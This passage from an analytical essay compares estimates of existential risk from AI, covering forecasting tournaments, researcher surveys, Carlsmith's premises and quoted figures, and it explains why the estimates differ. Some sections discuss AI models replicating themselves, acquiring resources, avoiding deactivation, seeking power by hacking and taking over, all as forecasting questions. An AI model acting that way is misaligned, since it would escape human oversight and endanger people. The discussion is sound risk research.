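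The difference over theory may come from the positions themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign for this one. That worry is reasonable, but those records come mostly from questions about the next two years and are much weaker evidence of who is right about 2100.

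### The questions that could narrow the gap by 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The researchers selected a few dozen from about 250 ideas. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Nearly all the sceptics would be more worried by such a finding. The concerned participants disagreed about what it would mean, because some thought it would show that testing worked.

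In the median pair of opponents, one person's estimate was 0.2% and the other's was 22.9%. The gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points if METR found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. They thought a negative result more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to narrow by about one point, or roughly 5%. Most of the narrowing would come from the more concerned person lowering their estimate after several years without such a finding.

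The 5% figure partly follows from how low the sceptics' estimates were. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't think it more than 10% likely that they will later raise it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then already exceed 0.1%. If a single likely event could bring the groups together, their estimates would already have been closer. Nobody measured how far several surprises at once would move them.

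Some questions about goals were useless. One asked whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models, in different domains, adopting the instrumental goals that the theory predicts. The answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. One participant thought such behaviour wasn't very difficult to demonstrate, and another thought everything depended on who judged it. The METR question would matter more to the sceptics because it concerns what AI could do in the real world. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

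The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of extinction to at least 5%, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The sceptics would mostly ignore the alignment researchers, so the answer to the second question would probably push the groups further apart.

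Most of the questions remain open until 2030. METR's early 2026 assessment of rogue deployments seems to fall short of a yes on the METR question. Another question is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking, but a yes also requires that the developer tried to disable or destroy the system, and ending some of its runs may not count.

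In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Kestin and Soares cite work showing that AI systems had reached that level by 2025. A follow-up from September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source.

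These errors are a reason to trust the sceptics less about the speed of AI progress. They matter less for the other three questions, since a person can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't want to kill us. The sceptics already expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century, so faster progress might not change their estimates for 2100 much.

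### Broader harms over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms were extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
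|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole period | 40% | 30% |

The medians for the separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over many centuries. The sceptics in this study didn't think advanced AI would be harmless. They gave a 4% probability to a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

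One person could reach 30% mostly by imagining miserable societies, and another could reach 40% mostly by imagining that everyone dies, so these estimates do not amount to agreement about extinction. Many of the participants also acknowledged that forecasts for the year 3000 are little more than guesses.

### How much of the disagreement is about goals

Neither study asked people how likely AI is to be goal-directed, so neither can give an exact share. But Rosenberg and colleagues did ask about extinction by 2100 from different causes, which allows a rough comparison:

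| Cause of extinction | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI, unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | about 17 |

When people misuse AI to cause extinction, they supply the motive, so disagreement about this case must be mostly about how capable AI will be, how hard it is to kill everybody, and whether society would prevent it. The ratio for this case is about 17. When AI causes extinction intentionally, the ratio is about 36 times as large. The extra factor presumably reflects disagreement about whether AI would have the goal of causing extinction, and about how much harder an AI would be to stop than a group of people. If so, these two questions account for somewhat more than half of the disagreement about intentional extinction by AI, measured on a logarithmic scale.

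At the end of the project, the groups' medians for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170, but their medians for the death of more than 60% of humanity differed by a factor of 32. Doubts that AI would kill the last survivors and prevent any recovery therefore seem to account for a factor of about five. Most of the disagreement about the broader harms concerned timing, since the ratio fell from 4.6 before 2100 to 1.3 over the whole thousand years. No comparison isolates the effect of society's response, although accounting for it led one participant to halve a 60% estimate. These shares of the disagreement overlap and come from the medians of 11 people on each side, so they can't be added up.

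Experts also seem to disagree more about *a*, how dangerous goal-directed AI would be, than about *g*, how likely such AI is. Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, but they mainly argued that even if AI had goals, those goals would not give it a reason to kill everybody. Field's respondents also disagreed less about self-preservation drives than about the off switch. Convincing such a sceptic that AI will pursue goals would therefore probably raise their estimate only slightly, unless they also came to believe that the goals would be lethal and that nobody would stop the AI in time.

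## Why published estimates are hard to compare

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a panel of superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's six premises. In May 2023 their median answers were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment, and 40% for the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 0.2%. But when the panel directly estimated the probability that all six would hold by 2070, the median was 1%. Separately, they estimated that if AGI exists by 2070, which they thought 40% likely, there is a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

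A journalist could write that superforecasters put the risk at 0.2%, 1% or 6%, and each figure would come from the same panel.

The gap between 0.2% and 1% may be partly arithmetic, because the product of a group's median estimates can differ from the median of its members' individual products. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives both premises 10%, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives them 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 1%, 9% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%. The panel may also have had the trouble with long chains of premises described earlier.

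The panel's first three medians multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So the panel thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people will be able to build planners, will want to, and will find them hard to align, but about 50 times less likely that this would end in catastrophe. Like the studies in the previous section, this suggests that the main disagreement is about how dangerous goal-directed AI would be, not how likely it is.

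### Which outcome counts

The same six medians imply a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and a 0.5% chance that it will permanently disempower nearly everybody. The last premise lowers that 0.5% to 0.2%. Carlsmith gave this premise 95%, and he considers it largely a matter of ethics. It concerns how bad such a future would be, so two people who expect the same future could still report different values of p(doom).

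In an online poll of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll's creator estimated that, if AGI is developed, there is a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. That person's p(doom) is therefore 15% if only mass death counts as doom and 75% if disempowerment counts too.

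Thresholds for deaths vary just as much. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article. That would be about 800 million people, but the other 7 billion could rebuild. A fairly high answer is therefore compatible with a very low probability of extinction, which the institute's 2022 tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The MIT study used a lower threshold still. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues recruited gave environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes even with mitigations, but few people have these risks in mind when they talk about doom.

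### By when

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that AI is more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade". The next decade runs to 2036, while this decade ends in about four years. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four.

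Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was "at least" 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate resembles Hubinger's but has no deadline. If a risk of 10% per decade continued for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If nearly all the danger came in the few years when AI first surpasses humans, the total over the century might be little more than 10%. Converting an estimate from one deadline to another therefore requires a view about when the danger will come.

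Researchers' answers can depend on how the question is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for AI Impacts and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. These should be nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by about 70 years. The format of the task question also mattered. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents stated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

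An explicit deadline seems to have made little difference to researchers' estimates of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and asked others the same question with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups, although 47% of those without the limit gave at least 10%, compared with 41% of those with it. The respondents may expect most of the danger within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

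### Given what

In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% when the question assumed AGI by 2070. The two answers are consistent if AGI by 2070 is about 38% likely and the risk without it is close to zero. Good Judgment's panel put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so in this case the assumption may explain nearly all of the difference.

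Other estimates assume that nobody slows AI down. Someone who expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if development continues, and a 50% chance that governments will stop it, should report 20% on that assumption and about 10% without it. Kestin and Soares adapted the 2023 survey's question for the audience at Harvard and added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" progress. The median answer before the talk fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added condition can't explain the whole gap, since the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, more than two years of rapid progress had passed, and they picked a range instead of writing a number. The two results don't show how much the condition contributed.

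### From which cause

Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking, while the general question in the AI Impacts survey covers any AI advance that leads to extinction or disempowerment, including through misuse. Other things being equal, estimates in response to the general question should be higher.

Grace and colleagues found the reverse when they asked a third group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Every catastrophe covered by the narrower question also counts under the general one, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. An estimate for one cause therefore can't safely serve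 as a minimum for all causes if different groups gave the two estimates.

The same researchers were less sure that AI will seek power than these answers might suggest. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median rating was below an even chance. A respondent could rate power-seeking as less likely than not and still give 10% for loss of control, since respondents did not have to give answers that fit a single account of how a catastrophe would happen.

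### How the question and the summary shape the number

Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that surpass us at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that such machines would be built, which should raise the risk. But the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% mean for the general extinction question. Dividing a fixed total among five outcomes may have left less for the worst one, and this format seems to have affected the answers more than the assumption did.

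People with less training in probability can be far more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which the 2022 tournament's research team asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower figures. AI researchers may be less affected, but a median of 5% may partly reflect that 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely".

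Survey estimates also depend on whether a report quotes the median or the mean. For the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published its analysis of 1,580 responses in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% a year earlier. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of a few percentage points in the share of respondents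 was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers' fear of extinction doubled.

### Who answers

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. All the groups were forecasting the same outcome by the same deadline, so the choice of group alone changed the figure by a factor of 12.

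Hand-picked interviewees can differ even more from the field. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but not good evidence of how many are.

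The AI Impacts surveys are broader but still leave people out. In the 2024 round, 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. Portfolio says that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences and a journal where those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias risk estimates in either direction, since people who expect rapid progress may expect great benefits, great dangers or both.

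*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the general question. The result matches the median from the latest survey of researchers, but it adds little independent evidence because language models learn from human text, which includes a lot of discussion of these surveys.

Surveys taken at different times are also hard to compare. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of that summer, but the two surveys also used different questions.

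### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects researchers' criticisms of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, covering both its questions and its choice of respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

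The question that told people to assume very advanced machines produced a lower mean estimate than the general question, which made no such assumption. The question that named loss of control as the cause was still vague, but it produced a higher median. Mitchell was right that prominent researchers replied less often, since those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. However, seniority made little difference to how people rated extremely bad outcomes. It is not known how authors at the ethics conferences would have answered.

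Katja Grace replied at greater length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried. It was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an influx of people already worried about AI can't explain it. Critics had also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace answers that such work has been easy to fund, and that much of the money went on paying respondents, which she did to reduce bias.

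Dietterich's most important objection, that most respondents are not analyzing the risk carefully, still stands. Grace largely agrees and calls the figures rough estimates. She defends them as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They are good enough for that, but they are much weaker evidence that the probability is nearer 5% than 1% or 15%.

### Personal and adjusted views

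A forecaster can report what the arguments alone suggest to them, or what they believe after taking into account that other sensible people disagree. One blogger who wrote about the 2022 tournament thought there was a 33% chance that AI would cause extinction, but lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% after considering how much lower the experts' and superforecasters' estimates were. Someone could fairly quote either figure as his estimate.

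Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards that of Good Judgment's superforecasters, partly because he had already allowed for many thoughtful people finding the risk lower than he does. Averaging his estimate with the superforecasters' would therefore count some of their scepticism twice. Most surveys ask for "your" probability, and respondents decide for themselves how much to defer to others.

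### What some well-known people have said

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the probability that AI will kill everybody in the next ten years, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia). He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Someone whose own figure was 5% or 20% could also call 10% a reasonable estimate, so Hinton's statement is weaker than "I think it is 10%". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published the same month, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control, without a number.

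| Person | Figure | Outcome and deadline | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026, BBC Newsnight |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction within the next decade | September 2026, on X |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction, with no deadline reported | 2026 interview |
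| Geoffrey Irving | About half | Human extinction, with no deadline reported | 2026 interview |
| Paul Christiano | None | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | About 20% | AI takes over and its goals are, or become, wrong for people | Growiec and Prettner's reconstruction, 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Cited by Field, 2025 |

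The figures for Amodei and Yampolskiy are second-hand, and the outcome listed for Amodei comes from Growiec and Prettner's formula and may not be the one he had in mind. Anyone comparing either man's figure with Hinton's would first need to find the original statement.

### Putting two estimates on a common footing

A rough conversion takes five steps:

1. Write down the outcome, deadline, condition and cause for each estimate.
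2. Choose a common target, preferably one that requires few guesses.
3. Remove a condition by multiplying the estimate by the condition's probability, then add any risk that remains if the condition fails.
4. Adjust the outcome, cause and deadline by estimating what share of the probability belongs to the target. Use a low and a high guess for each share.
5. Compare the resulting ranges, and treat the estimates as conflicting only if the ranges don't overlap.

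The superforecasters' 6% and 1% from the start of this section both concern extinction or something similarly drastic, caused by AI that people fail to control. But the 6% is the estimated risk by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, while the 1% is the estimated risk by 2070 whether or not AGI arrives. It is better to compare them as unconditional risks by 2070, because extending the 1% to 2200 would require a guess about AGI that arrives after 2070, a case the 6% doesn't cover.

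Removing the condition gives 0.40 × 6%, or 2.4%, by 2200. This multiplies two medians, so it is only approximate. The panel didn't say how much of that risk falls before 2070. If AGI arrived only shortly before then, most of the danger would still be to come. Suppose the share is between 20% and 60%:

- Low: 0.20 × 2.4% ≈ 0.5%.
- High: 0.60 × 2.4% ≈ 1.4%.

AI that falls short of AGI could add a little to both. The panel thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070, so they evidently distinguished between the two. The direct answer of 1% lies inside the range, so the 6% and the 1% probably reflect much the same belief. The 0.2% is too low to fit the range, since less than a tenth of the risk would have to fall before 2070, so multiplying the premises probably did understate what the panel believed.

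The procedure fails if an estimate has no number, like Christiano's, or if the answers don't separate the outcome we're asking about from much milder ones, as in the MIT study. An estimate with no deadline is nearly as hard to use, unless we know when the person expects the danger to come. Lower bounds are also hard to compare. Hubinger said more than 10% and Nanda said at least 10%, so even if both had meant the next ten years, we couldn't tell which of them thinks extinction is more likely.
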